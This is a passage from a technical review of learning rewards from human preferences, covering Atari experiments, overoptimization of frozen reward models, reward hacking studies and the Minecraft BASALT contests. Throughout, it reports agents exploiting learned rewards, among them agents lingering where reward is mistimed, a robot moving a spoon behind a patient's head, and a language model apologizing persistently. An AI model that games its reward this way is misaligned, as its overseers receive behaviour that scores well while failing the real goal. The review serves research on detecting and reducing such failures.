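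### Human labels against simulated ones

The human judges were contractors with no experience in reinforcement learning, and they received the same instructions as in the 2017 study. Their labels gave better results than simulated ones in BeamRider, similar results in most games, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Human labels had failed in Q*bert in the 2017 study but did not fail there this time. The Q*bert reward model trained on human labels did not distinguish clips in which the agent colored one tile from clips in which it colored two, but its total reward over 1,000 steps still matched the score well.

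Ibarz and colleagues found that the contractors made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons. To test how much this mattered, they added errors to the simulated labels at various rates. Errors at the human rate had little effect in most games but did significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Very few comparisons in that game involve any points, so each wrong answer probably matters more.

Random errors may be a harsher test than human errors, because people are more likely to err when two clips are nearly alike. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment outside Atari that replaced the human judge with a small vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images. The model chose wrongly in about 46% of comparisons, mostly between similar images, but the agent still learned. When the researchers introduced the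 same share of errors at random, training failed completely.

The contractors also judged clips on things the score does not count. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game takes away no points for dying. The agent became passive, which helped it avoid death but made it explore poorly. In Pong and Breakout, they favored clips in which the agent hit the ball over clips in which it scored. Under the resulting reward model, the agent sometimes benefited from missing the ball on purpose, because the restart offered an easy hit. These preferences are reasonable for a person coaching a beginner, and simulated labels would not have reproduced them at any error rate.

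Frequent disagreement with the true reward can thus come from carelessness or a different goal. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), human labels for a simulated robot hand contradicted the true reward much more often, in 60% of comparisons on one dataset and 55% on another. Random guessing would contradict it about half the time, so some of the judges may have been applying their own standard, though the researchers treat the disagreement as noise.

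Ibarz and colleagues expected human judges to have an advantage in games that are hard to explore, because a person can reward a promising move long before it earns points. In their labels, the contractors did try to do this, preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This led to what the researchers call "reward pits", situations that the reward model scored highly and in which the agent stayed, repeating the same fruitless behavior.

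The reward model still received only four images at a time, which suggests how a pit forms. If judges prefer clips in which the character approaches a ladder, the model may learn to give a high score to any image of the character near the ladder. The agent can then earn more reward by staying there than by climbing, especially if no judge has yet seen a clip from the next room.

People may also approve of an action because it improves on the agent's current behavior. COACH, a method described by Zhang and colleagues, interprets feedback this way. If that is right, people should stop praising a first step toward the ladder once the agent takes it reliably. A reward model fitted to all past comparisons would still count the earlier approval. However, COACH uses direct praise and criticism, and none of these Atari studies tested whether the same holds for comparisons.

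Human guidance of this kind helped in Enduro in 2017, and it probably explains the BeamRider result here. In Enduro, progress toward passing a car leads directly to passing it, so rewarding progress and rewarding points encourage the same driving. In Montezuma's Revenge, the route to the next reward may lead away from the place where the agent just earned approval. Demonstrations conveyed the route more reliably because they showed all of it.

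Despite these problems, agents persistently exploited the reward model only when the researchers froze it, in experiments described in a later section. With online feedback, the true score sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, especially when many labels were wrong, but the drops were temporary.

### Later Atari studies

Later Atari studies of human preferences moved from online feedback to offline training, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded play and does not act in the game until its evaluation. Ibarz and colleagues had instead used recordings to prepare the agent for playing.

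Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) built *Uni-RLHF*, a platform for collecting human feedback, and used it to gather crowdsourced labels for 30 tasks. In their Atari experiments, with 2,000 comparisons per game, crowd labels gave better results than simulated ones, the reverse of the 2018 finding. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues filtered the crowd's answers twice to remove unreliable ones, and because offline methods generally keep the agent close to the recorded play, which leaves it less opportunity to find a reward pit and stay in it.

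In 2026, Yang and colleagues tested OPRIDE, their method for choosing informative pairs, with human judges on five Atari games. Fifteen people with gaming experience each made 50 comparisons per game. That gave 750 comparisons per game, about a ninth as many as in the full 2018 schedule. OPRIDE outscored four other offline methods in every game. In Q*bert, for example, it averaged 13,535 points, compared with 8,294 for the next best method.

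OPRIDE also includes a safeguard against errors in the reward model, which receives no corrections while the agent trains. OPRIDE gives less weight to distant rewards where its networks disagree most about total future reward, so doubtful predictions have less influence on earlier decisions. Yang and colleagues credit this safeguard with part of the Atari result, but they tested its separate contribution only on simulated robot tasks. Their Atari experiments also include no run with simulated labels, so they do not show how much human judgment raised or lowered the scores. The scores cannot be compared directly with those of 2018 either, because the results of offline training depend heavily on how good the recorded play is.

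## Atari tests of overoptimization with a frozen reward model

In the 2018 Atari experiments, the reward model kept changing while the agent trained, so a high final score could mean that the reward model had learned the game's objective, or only that new comparisons had corrected its errors in time. To distinguish these cases, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent against it for 50 million steps. For three games, they also plotted the predicted reward alongside the game score over the course of training.

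The labels behind these reward models were almost certainly simulated, because only the setups with simulated labels had several runs to choose from.

The new agent, trained with the finished reward model, did not score significantly better in any game than agents trained with online feedback. A finished model should be easier to learn from than an unfinished one, which is at first based on only 500 comparisons. The new agent scored much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The plots show the predicted reward rising while the game score collapses, which is a clear case of overoptimization. Ibarz and colleagues report no comparable damage in the other six games.

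Each plot shows a single run, so the size of the collapse is uncertain. The researchers say the new agent trained "from scratch" but don't specify whether it first imitated the recordings. The test therefore can't show whether imitation pretraining protects an agent from overoptimizing a frozen reward model.

### Reward at the wrong moment

The collapse is surprising because the reward models had fitted the games fairly well. Ibarz and colleagues compared total predicted reward with total true reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. With simulated labels, the totals generally agreed, especially over the longer stretches. Over the shorter ones, the model often placed the reward at slightly the wrong time. The researchers suggest that an agent can exploit this in games where it can collect the mistimed reward without doing what earns the points.

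Comparisons permit such errors because they constrain only the total reward predicted for a clip. Suppose that picking up a key earns a true reward of 1, but the model instead predicts 0.1 for each of the ten steps in which the character approaches the key. A clip that shows the whole approach and the pickup gets a total of 1 either way, so comparing such clips doesn't expose the error. The total is also right for an agent that always takes the key, but an agent that lingers just short of it for 1,000 steps gets a predicted reward of 100 and a true reward of 0.

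This would also explain why the 1,000-step totals looked so good. They came from the play of an agent that had trained together with the reward model and had learned to score. A new agent takes a different route through the game and can linger in places where the old agent never stayed. The "reward pits" of the previous section came from human judges who rewarded promising moves, but here the agent found something to exploit even though the simulated judge made no mistakes.

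### How online feedback closes a loophole

If the agent starts lingering while comparisons are still being collected, clips of the lingering soon appear among the pairs to be compared. Ibarz and colleagues liken this to adversarial training, in which a network trains on inputs that currently fool it.

Even a tie helps correct an inflated score. In the example, a 25-step clip of lingering has a predicted total of 2.5. If the program pairs it with a clip in which nothing happens and the predicted total is 0, the reward model assigns a probability of 0.92 to the judge preferring the lingering clip. Neither clip scores any points, so the simulated judge labels the pair a tie. The slope of the loss is then 0.92 − 0.5 = 0.42, and training lowers the lingering clip's predicted total.

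The correction takes time, however, because late in training the judge saw only about ten clips from every 100,000 steps of play. If lingering fills a fifth of the play, about two of those ten clips will show it, but if it fills a hundredth, only about one clip per million steps will. The judge therefore has little chance to correct an exploit before it becomes common.

This delay probably explains the temporary drops in game score that occurred even with online feedback, and wrong labels would make the delay longer. In a task without a score, such drops would be hard to notice. An experimenter who stopped training during a drop would keep a bad agent, even though its predicted reward would be the highest so far.

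### Comparisons collected only at the start

Christiano and colleagues had removed online feedback in a different way in 2017. In one ablation, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning, when the agent was still pressing buttons at random. Each run used about 5,000 simulated labels, and the results are averages of three runs.

The agents performed poorly. In Pong, they sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which produced extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The researchers attribute this to the agent's play moving away from the situations in the early comparisons, so that the reward model captures only part of the true reward. This explanation fits Pong well, because an agent playing at random constantly misses the ball and almost never wins a point, so the early clips contain many examples of what to avoid and few of what to aim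 for.

In Pong, an agent that never loses a point is still far better than a random agent, which loses by 21, so the true score stalls rather than collapsing. The reward model was incomplete, and no amount of further training against it would have taught the agent to win.

The frozen models of 2018 did not have this gap because their comparisons covered a whole training run, from the first clips to skilled play, and they did no comparable damage in Pong. Covering skilled play therefore seems necessary, but the results in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye show that it isn't enough.

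### Retraining new agents on old reward models

The 2018 study gave the frozen-model test half a page and did not examine what makes the failure more or less likely. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues studied that question in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), using simulated preferences on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and in a small grid-like world. They trained one agent together with a reward model, froze the model, used it to train new agents, and scored all the agents by the true reward.

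On HalfCheetah, the first agent's training between rounds of comparisons ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, while the number of comparisons stayed the same. More training made the first agent better but the new agents worse. Each setting had ten reward models and five new agents per model, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The researchers hypothesize that a well-practised agent soon produces only good clips, so the comparisons mostly distinguish good running from very good running, and few cover the steps from bad to good. A reward model fitted to these comparisons may be no use to a beginner. The same change had no significant effect in the small world, so the finding may not be general. If it does apply to games, a reward model fitted to a strong pretrained agent's play would suit that agent but could fail with one that starts out weaker.

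Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that a reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of such failures. They used three simulated robot tasks with 52,326 simulated comparisons each, nearly eight times as many as in the full Atari schedule of 2018. The reward models predicted new comparisons almost perfectly, but the agents trained on them mostly failed.

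| Task | Correct predictions on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | Folded its arm and spun |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | Moved the spoon past the mouth, behind the head |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | Turned the end of its arm in circles |

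The failed agents earned more predicted reward than agents trained on the true reward did, so the learning algorithm was not at fault. In nearly all the recorded trajectories for the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model could therefore rank almost every pair of trajectories correctly by using how far back the spoon had moved instead of its distance from the mouth. Reinforcement learning then moved the spoon to positions where the two measures differ.

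Games can contain the same kind of coincidence. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so agents can confuse running right with getting the coin. Those agents trained on the real reward, but the same ambiguity would affect a reward model fitted to comparisons of such play.

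Tien and colleagues also provide the main evidence against relying on online feedback. In a preliminary experiment, they sampled ten trajectories from the current agent, compared them with one another and with the old data, and updated the reward model and the agent. They repeated this cycle 50 times. The reward model's error on test comparisons stayed low, but the agent still performed badly. Online feedback did correct the Atari agents' exploits, so whether it works seems to depend on the task or on details of the procedure, such as how quickly new comparisons outweigh old ones. Neither study isolated the cause of the difference.

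### Rewards that people wrote by hand

An agent can also exploit a hand-written reward, as in the CoastRunners boat race. McKinney and colleagues credit Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) with the first systematic experiments on this. Those experiments used hand-written proxy rewards, simplified stand-ins for the true goal. Making the agent more capable, for instance by enlarging its network, sometimes raised the proxy reward but lowered the true reward.

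Pan's results concern hand-written proxies, so they do not show that a more capable game agent would exploit a learned reward model more. A hand-written proxy has a fixed flaw that a person can find in the code. For example, a proxy might reward the average speed of traffic, which an agent can raise by blocking the on-ramps. The errors of a learned reward depend on which clips the judge happened to see, and they differ even between two networks trained on the same comparisons.

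In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a network to add a correction to a hand-written proxy reward. The network learns from simulated preferences between the current agent's trajectories and those of a reference policy. If the proxy already ranks a pair correctly, training keeps the correction close to zero. Otherwise, it favors lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising that of the better one, because most exploits come from rewards that are too high.

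They then ran the retraining test on their repaired rewards, using new agents and longer training. On simulated tasks of traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose management, the new agents came close to the best possible performance. On the glucose task, performance got worse when training ran substantially longer than during the repair. The researchers advise training a new agent for the same number of steps as the original. A learned reward can therefore be used after the comparisons stop, but only for roughly as much optimization as it has already held up under.

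### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

When fresh comparisons are too expensive, an experimenter can try to make the frozen reward model harder to exploit by averaging several networks. McKinney and colleagues tested this in a world of two rooms joined by a doorway, where the true reward came from staying in the inner room. The first agent soon stayed there, so few comparisons covered the outer room. A single network's predictions for the outer room were close to arbitrary, and some exceeded any reward available in the inner room. Some new agents did better than the first agent, but almost as many earned close to nothing.

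When the reward model averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first, mostly because averaging makes extreme predictions rare. If five networks make unrelated errors of typical size 1, their average has a typical error of about 0.45. The ensemble made almost no difference to the agents that trained together with the reward model, so a study that evaluated only those agents would have missed the benefit.

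Averaging cannot remove an error that all the networks share. The Pong ablation seems to be such a case. Christiano and colleagues removed one component at a time, so they presumably kept their three-network ensemble when they removed online feedback. All three networks were trained on the same early clips and lacked the same information about winning points.

Averaging the scores from several reward networks also hides how much the networks disagree. Three networks might score one trajectory 5, 1 and 0, and another 2, 2 and 2. Both trajectories average 2, but the first average is much less certain. An uncertainty penalty subtracts more from the average when the networks disagree more. A stricter version uses the lowest score, which is 0 for the first trajectory and 2 for the second.

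Most of the work on these methods concerns language models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed them for that setting, and the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) lists uncertainty estimates from ensembles as a practical remedy. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) describe the earlier gains from ensembles as limited, but consider it promising to combine ensembles with cautious optimization. The closest example on Atari is OPRIDE's safeguard against doubtful predictions, but its separate effect in those games is unknown.

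Tien and colleagues trained a second network to recognize behavior unlike that in the reward model's training data, and subtracted its output from the reward. Performance got even worse, apparently because the agent learned to exploit the second network too. This is not direct evidence against the usual KL penalty, which measures distance from the starting policy rather than from the reward model's data.

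### The overoptimization curve in language models

The Atari plots show that the true score can fall, but they don't give a rule for when it will. Gao and colleagues found such a rule for language models in 2022. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human judge and called its score the gold score. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of them. They then optimized a language model against each smaller model and tracked the gold score.

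They plotted the gold score against the distance $d$ that the policy had moved from its starting point. This distance is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how much the policy's probabilities have changed. The researchers tried two ways of raising the predicted reward. One was best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. The other was reinforcement learning. The gold scores followed

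$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fitted separately for each method. In both formulas, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly errors in the reward model cancel it. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, reinforcement learning reaches its best gold score of about 1.36 at a distance of 2.7. By a distance of 7.4 the whole gain has disappeared. The researchers note that the second formula probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

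Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline came later and the peak was higher. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. That threshold can't apply to games in general, since 1,133 comparisons were enough to improve on imitation in seven Atari games. A larger policy did not overoptimize more than a smaller one. This differs from Pan's result with hand-written proxies, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes.

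They also found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was the same with or without it. They caution that this may depend on their training settings.

The formula also predicts the value of online feedback. If an experimenter covers the same distance in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$. In the example, four rounds would raise the gain at distance 7.4 from zero to about 5.1. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round and that distances add up. The researchers expected the prediction to fail for very short rounds.

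Wolf and colleagues later ran four such rounds, again with a large reward model as the judge. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, and for most methods the gains became small after the third. This agrees in direction with the logarithm in the prediction. A small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth round with every method. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives. This supports keeping every comparison, as the 2018 Atari study did, rather than only the latest 3,000, as in 2017. Policies that had exploited an early reward model often failed to recover unless the researchers restarted them from the original policy. The Atari agents did recover without a restart, perhaps because their comparisons arrived continuously.

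Exploits of this kind still occur. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model apologized persistently until training collapsed. The paper proposes giving the reward model access to the policy's internal activations so that it can adapt as the policy changes.

### Measuring the curve for a game agent

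Gao and colleagues called for tests of their formulas in other settings. The two original Atari studies cannot serve as tests because they recorded scores against training time instead of distance from the starting policy. That distance would also have meant little for the 2018 agent, which chose actions by estimated value rather than learned probabilities. The success curves of the console-game agent, covered in a later section, likewise show the true score over training.

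An agent pretrained by imitation is better suited to the measurement, since it outputs a probability for every action and has a meaningful starting policy. However, its distance would be on a different scale, because a language model's divergence covers one answer, while a game agent makes about 600 decisions in a minute of play. A divergence of only 0.01 per decision would add up to 6 over that minute, about as much as choosing the best of 1,000 answers. Fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would therefore depend on episode length, and an experimenter could not use the language-model results to choose a safe stopping distance.

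## Minecraft competitions scored by human judges

The MineRL BASALT contests of 2021 and 2022, part of the yearly machine-learning conference NeurIPS, asked teams to build agents for Minecraft, a game in which players explore a world made of blocks, gather materials and build with them. BASALT stands for Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks. The organizers chose tasks that have no score, whereas the Atari researchers could check most of their agents against a hidden game score. A short text defined each task, the software returned no reward, and people watched videos to decide which agent had done better.

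| Task | What the agent had to do | Time limit in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Find a natural cave, without digging down from the surface, and end the episode inside it | 3 minutes |
| MakeWaterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall in the mountains, then take a scenic picture of it | 5 minutes |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Build a pen next to a village house and enclose at least two animals of one kind, without harming the village | 5 minutes |
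| BuildVillageHouse | Build a new house in the style of the village, without harming the village, then give a short tour of it | 12 minutes |

Minecraft has no camera, so the organizers treated the last frame of the episode as the agent's picture. The agent had to end the episode itself, by throwing a snowball in 2021 and by pressing Escape in 2022.

The contest's proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021), gives a reason for moving away from Atari. In many Atari games, an agent that does the wrong thing soon dies or gets stuck, so even agents that only seek out new situations tend to score well. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the agent learned the goal from feedback, because the game itself reveals part of it. An agent in a Minecraft village gets far fewer hints. It can mine, farm or wander for a whole episode, and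 only the instructions, the recordings or a person's judgment can show that the task is to build a house.

### How the judges ranked the agents

In each match, a judge watched two agents attempt the same task in the same test world, then picked the better one or declared a draw. The organizers converted the results into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for ranking game players. TrueSkill represents each agent's skill as a bell curve centered on the estimated skill, with a wider curve meaning more uncertainty. When one agent wins, TrueSkill raises its estimated skill and lowers the loser's, by more when the result is surprising or the estimates are uncertain.

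Like the Bradley-Terry model, this gives a relative scale. To combine the four tasks, the organizers normalized the ratings on each one,

$$\hat x = \frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)}$$

where $x$ is an agent's rating and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the ratings on that task. The lower limit of 1 matters when every agent fails in much the same way. If two ratings differ by 0.1 and $\sigma$ is 0.05, dividing by $\sigma$ would turn a trivial difference into a gap of 2 points. The overall score averages the four tasks, so 0 is roughly the average for that year's field, and scores from different years are not comparable.

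The human judges' comparisons ranked agents that had already finished training, so a team that wanted to train a reward model had to collect its own comparisons or generate them by rule.

### The 2021 contest

Teams received 40 to 80 recordings of people attempting each task, some of them unsuccessful, and a working behavior-cloning agent to build on. The organizers retrained the leading entries from the submitted code, allowing a total of four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback for all four tasks. That averages one day of computing per task, which is little time for reinforcement learning. At Minecraft's normal speed of 20 steps a second, one copy of the game produces about 1.7 million steps in a day, whereas the Atari agents had trained for 50 million steps.

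The table shows the normalized ratings that human judges gave the top three teams and the organizers' baseline.

| Entry | Method submitted | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | Hand-written rules with learned parts | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.67 |
| obsidian | Imitation by inferring values from recordings | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| NotYourRL | Imitation, after dropping a reward model | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
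| Baseline | Behavior cloning | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.21 |

Of these teams, only NotYourRL trained a reward model from comparisons, following the 2018 Atari method of Ibarz and colleagues. The team ran short of time and labeled the pairs of clips by rule instead of asking people, according to *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Clips from human recordings always ranked above clips of the agent, which always ranked above clips of random play. Later clips in an episode also ranked above earlier ones, because the team assumed that most of the reward comes near the end. The retrospective doesn't give the number of these simulated preferences.

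The reward model predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but training on its reward did not visibly improve the agent. NotYourRL submitted an agent trained only by imitation, so its third place is not evidence for reward learning. The retrospective suggests that the labels separated good clips from bad ones but did not carry enough information about the task. For example, a network could learn to recognize human play by its steadier camera movement without learning what a waterfall looks like. Ibarz and colleagues had also used automatic labels that favored recorded play, but combined them with comparisons based on the game's score. The retrospective adds that real human judgments would most likely have helped, but the team did not test this.

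Obsidian inferred a reward from demonstrations alone, without comparisons. Its algorithm, IQ-Learn, uses the recordings to estimate the value of each action, and the change in value from one situation to the next implies a reward. Obsidian's network also had a memory of earlier images, which helped it stay near a finished waterfall and end the episode there, whereas similar agents without a memory moved away.

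The winning entry, from KAIROS, relied mostly on hand-written rules. A program with fixed stages determined when the agent searched for flat ground, built a pen or lured animals. The program identified the agent's situation using a classifier, which the team trained on 81,888 images they had labeled with categories such as "inside a cave". A network trained by imitation controlled the walking.

In *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*, Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) then tested how much each part of their system contributed by collecting 268 comparisons between four kinds of player from seven people. For task performance, recorded humans had a TrueSkill rating of 32.6, the full system 25.5, a version that walked at random 24.2, and pure behavior cloning 20.3. The standard deviations were between 1.4 and 1.9, so the learned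 walking made no clear difference. Most of the advantage over pure imitation must have come from the rules and the classifier. The judges also found the pure imitation agent less humanlike than the rule-based one. The team attributed this to the imitation agent having no hand-written routine for getting out of water.

The top three teams' scores are too close to rank their methods. An individual rating had a standard deviation of about 0.7, and Shah and colleagues say that another round of judging might have produced a different order. Each of the three also did best on a different task. All three clearly beat the baseline, but no team made much progress on the house-building task, and even on FindCave, the easiest task, the best agents succeeded far less often than people.

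None of the top teams used live human feedback, although the contest was meant to encourage it. The organizers think the approach is hard to get started with, because a team without a reward function can't easily tell whether a change has improved its agent. The public leaderboard was little help because it had too few judgments to be reliable, and its ranking was completely different from the final one. The proposal had suggested that teams first test their methods with simulated preferences on a tree-chopping task with a known reward, which could at least reveal faults in the training code.

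### How VPT changed the 2022 contest

The second contest's organizers wanted teams to improve a pretrained agent with human feedback, and they supplied OpenAI's VPT, a policy that learned to play Minecraft largely from online videos, as the starting point. Such videos are plentiful but show only the screen, while imitation also needs the player's key presses and mouse movements. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes a method for filling in the missing actions.

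1. Paid contractors played Minecraft while software recorded the screen, keyboard and mouse. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, put the recordings at about 2,000 hours.
2. A network called an inverse dynamics model learned from these recordings to infer which action the player had taken between one image and the next. This is easier than choosing an action, because the result is already visible.
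3. The inverse dynamics model labeled the online videos with its inferred actions, and a second network learned to imitate the labeled play.

The second step needs little data, since about $2,000 worth of contractor play was enough to make a huge collection of unlabeled video usable. The finished policy can walk around and explore from the start, using the same keyboard and mouse actions as a person.

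The teams also received far more recordings than in 2021. The organizers first reported over 600 hours, but later counted 361 hours in the released recordings. The baseline was now VPT fine-tuned on the recordings for each task. It still had trouble with tasks that had several stages. A thesis, *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), attributes this to VPT's short window of observations, which keeps the agent from carrying out long plans.

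Retraining was still limited to four days of computing, on a machine with one Tesla K80 graphics processor, and ten hours of human feedback, now with contractors connected to the training program to answer its queries. The rules on the contest website, AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022*, allowed VPT without restriction but limited other uploaded models and data to 30 megabytes, so teams couldn't upload a large reward model trained in advance.

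### The reward-model entries of 2022

Two teams set out to learn a reward from human comparisons. KAIROS returned with a new algorithm, preference-based IQ-learning, which Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*. The team used online feedback from people who compared videos of the agent's attempts. The reward model was VPT with an added output layer, fitted using the Bradley-Terry formula. The algorithm trained the agent's value network to match the recordings, as in IQ-Learn, and at the same time to raise the learned reward.

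Two further penalties kept the KAIROS policy close to the recorded actions and to its own previous version. The second penalty measures a KL divergence, as is common, but the usual KL penalty holds the agent near its starting policy, while this one lets it move far from that policy in small steps.

The second team, KABasalt, planned to pretrain its agent by imitation, fit a reward model to preferences and then use reinforcement learning. The team spent much of its effort making VPT work with two standard libraries for imitation and reinforcement learning. The retrospective describes the reward-modeling approach as the team's aim, but doesn't make clear how much of it the submitted agent used. It also doesn't report how many comparisons either team collected.

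The table shows the normalized ratings from human judges for these two teams, the top three, and the agents and people that the organizers added for reference.

| Entry | Method | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human player 2 | | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human player 1 | | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st) | Hand-written rules, image detectors and fine-tuned VPT | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
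| UniTeam (2nd) | Copying actions from the most similar recorded situation | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (3rd) | Imitation with more weight on rare actions | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Baseline | VPT fine-tuned by imitation | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS (9th) | Imitation plus a reward model from human comparisons | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
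| KABasalt (11th) | Reward model planned after imitation | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random | Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

Both teams that pursued reward learning scored slightly below plain imitation. The winner, GoUp, again combined learning with hand-written rules. It labeled about 26,000 images to train networks that recognize caves, animals, flat ground and mountaintops. A fine-tuned VPT moved the agent, and scripts built the house from fixed sequences for pillars, walls and doors. UniTeam's agent used VPT's internal representation of the images to find a similar situation in the recordings, then copied the recorded player's actions until the two situations became too different.

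All the agents scored far below the human players. GoUp came closest on the waterfall, with 1.21 against the humans' 1.94 and 2.42, but on the animal pen it scored 0.28 against about 2.5.

The KAIROS result doesn't show that human comparisons were useless, because its entry differed from the baseline in the imitation algorithm, the penalties and the reward model, and the contest had no version of the same system without comparisons. The comparisons may have helped an otherwise weak system or harmed a better one. There may also have been too few comparisons, or too little training time, for the agent to benefit. Estimating the reward model's effect would require a version of the system with one part replaced, like the one Goecks and colleagues had for their 2021 agent.

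Overoptimization is just as hard to detect. The true score is the judges' opinion of the agent's behavior, and the judges rated each agent only once, after training. To see whether predicted reward and human opinion diverged, someone would have to save the agent at several points in training and have people judge each version. Shah and colleagues estimated in the proposal that judging one submission would cost about $100, so judging five saved versions would have cost roughly $500.

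Human judging has one clear advantage over the Atari tests that used simulated preferences. In BASALT, people judged the behavior directly, so an agent that had exploited its reward model by standing near a half-built pen would have lost its matches. Judges would still have missed an exploit that also looked like success on video.

Milani and colleagues describe a conflict between the ranking and the contest's purpose, and do not blame the low scores on learned rewards as such. The rules allowed any method, and a team could usually place well without using the kind of feedback that the organizers wanted to study. They cite KAIROS as a team that pursued the contest's purpose and ranked lower as a result. Both reward-learning teams received research prizes, which went to interesting ideas regardless of score. The organizers recommended providing several working baselines in future contests,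 so that a team interested in comparisons would not have to build all the software first.

### The judgments in BEDD

The organizers released the recordings and judges' answers from 2022 as a dataset, described in *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023). It contains 3,049 comparisons between 17 players: 13 teams' agents, the imitation baseline, a random agent and two of the paper's authors. The judges were 65 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They had to pass a test of basic Minecraft knowledge and justify each choice in writing, and the organizers discarded 417 poor answers. The 2021 contest had used a small pool of contractors, who declared a draw in 80% of matches. In 2022, the rate was 28% for caves and 44% for animal pens. The agents had improved, but the change of judges may also explain part of the drop.

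For each pair of videos, the judges also answered questions about specific qualities, such as which player seemed more human or did less harm to the village. BEDD contains 27,905 judgments, including the overall choices. The judges' answers about specific qualities explain some of the ratings. GoUp's agent created waterfalls nearly as often as the human players did, but judges thought it chose worse locations and took worse pictures. In the cave task, it searched sensible areas but often failed to find a cave, which suggests a weakness in its cave detector.

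None of the separate questions would make a safe reward on its own. The random agent, for example, did well on avoiding harm simply because it accomplished so little. The dataset paper gives a similar warning about measures such as the number of blocks placed or the distance walked. Experimenters can use them to monitor training, but an agent trained on them can easily exploit them.

Judgments of whole episodes are expensive. The BEDD judges averaged 5.12 minutes per comparison, and the full set cost $14,849, or nearly $5 each. Christiano and colleagues got 5,500 comparisons of Atari clips for about $36 of labor. The contest's ten hours of feedback would produce about 117 comparisons for all four tasks at the BEDD judges' pace, or 7,200 to 12,000 at the three to five seconds of an Atari comparison. The BEDD judges answered more questions than a reward model needs, so a team could work faster.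 But a clip of under two seconds rarely shows whether a house suits its village or whether the animals are still in the pen.

Milani and colleagues hoped that others would train reward models on the dataset to improve agents and automate some of the judging. Excluding draws, the dataset has only 411 to 521 comparisons per task, compared with 1,133 per game in the smallest Atari schedule of 2018. The comparisons also cover only the behavior of these 17 players, so a reward model trained on them and then frozen could fail, as happened on Atari, once an agent behaves in ways that none of the 17 did.

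### Later uses of the tasks and recordings

Later researchers have used BASALT material for other purposes. *Incremental Hierarchical Tucker Decomposition* (2024) uses the contest's recorded videos to test a compression algorithm. *PLAICraft* (2025), which introduces another Minecraft dataset, cites BEDD as a more systematic way to evaluate agents.

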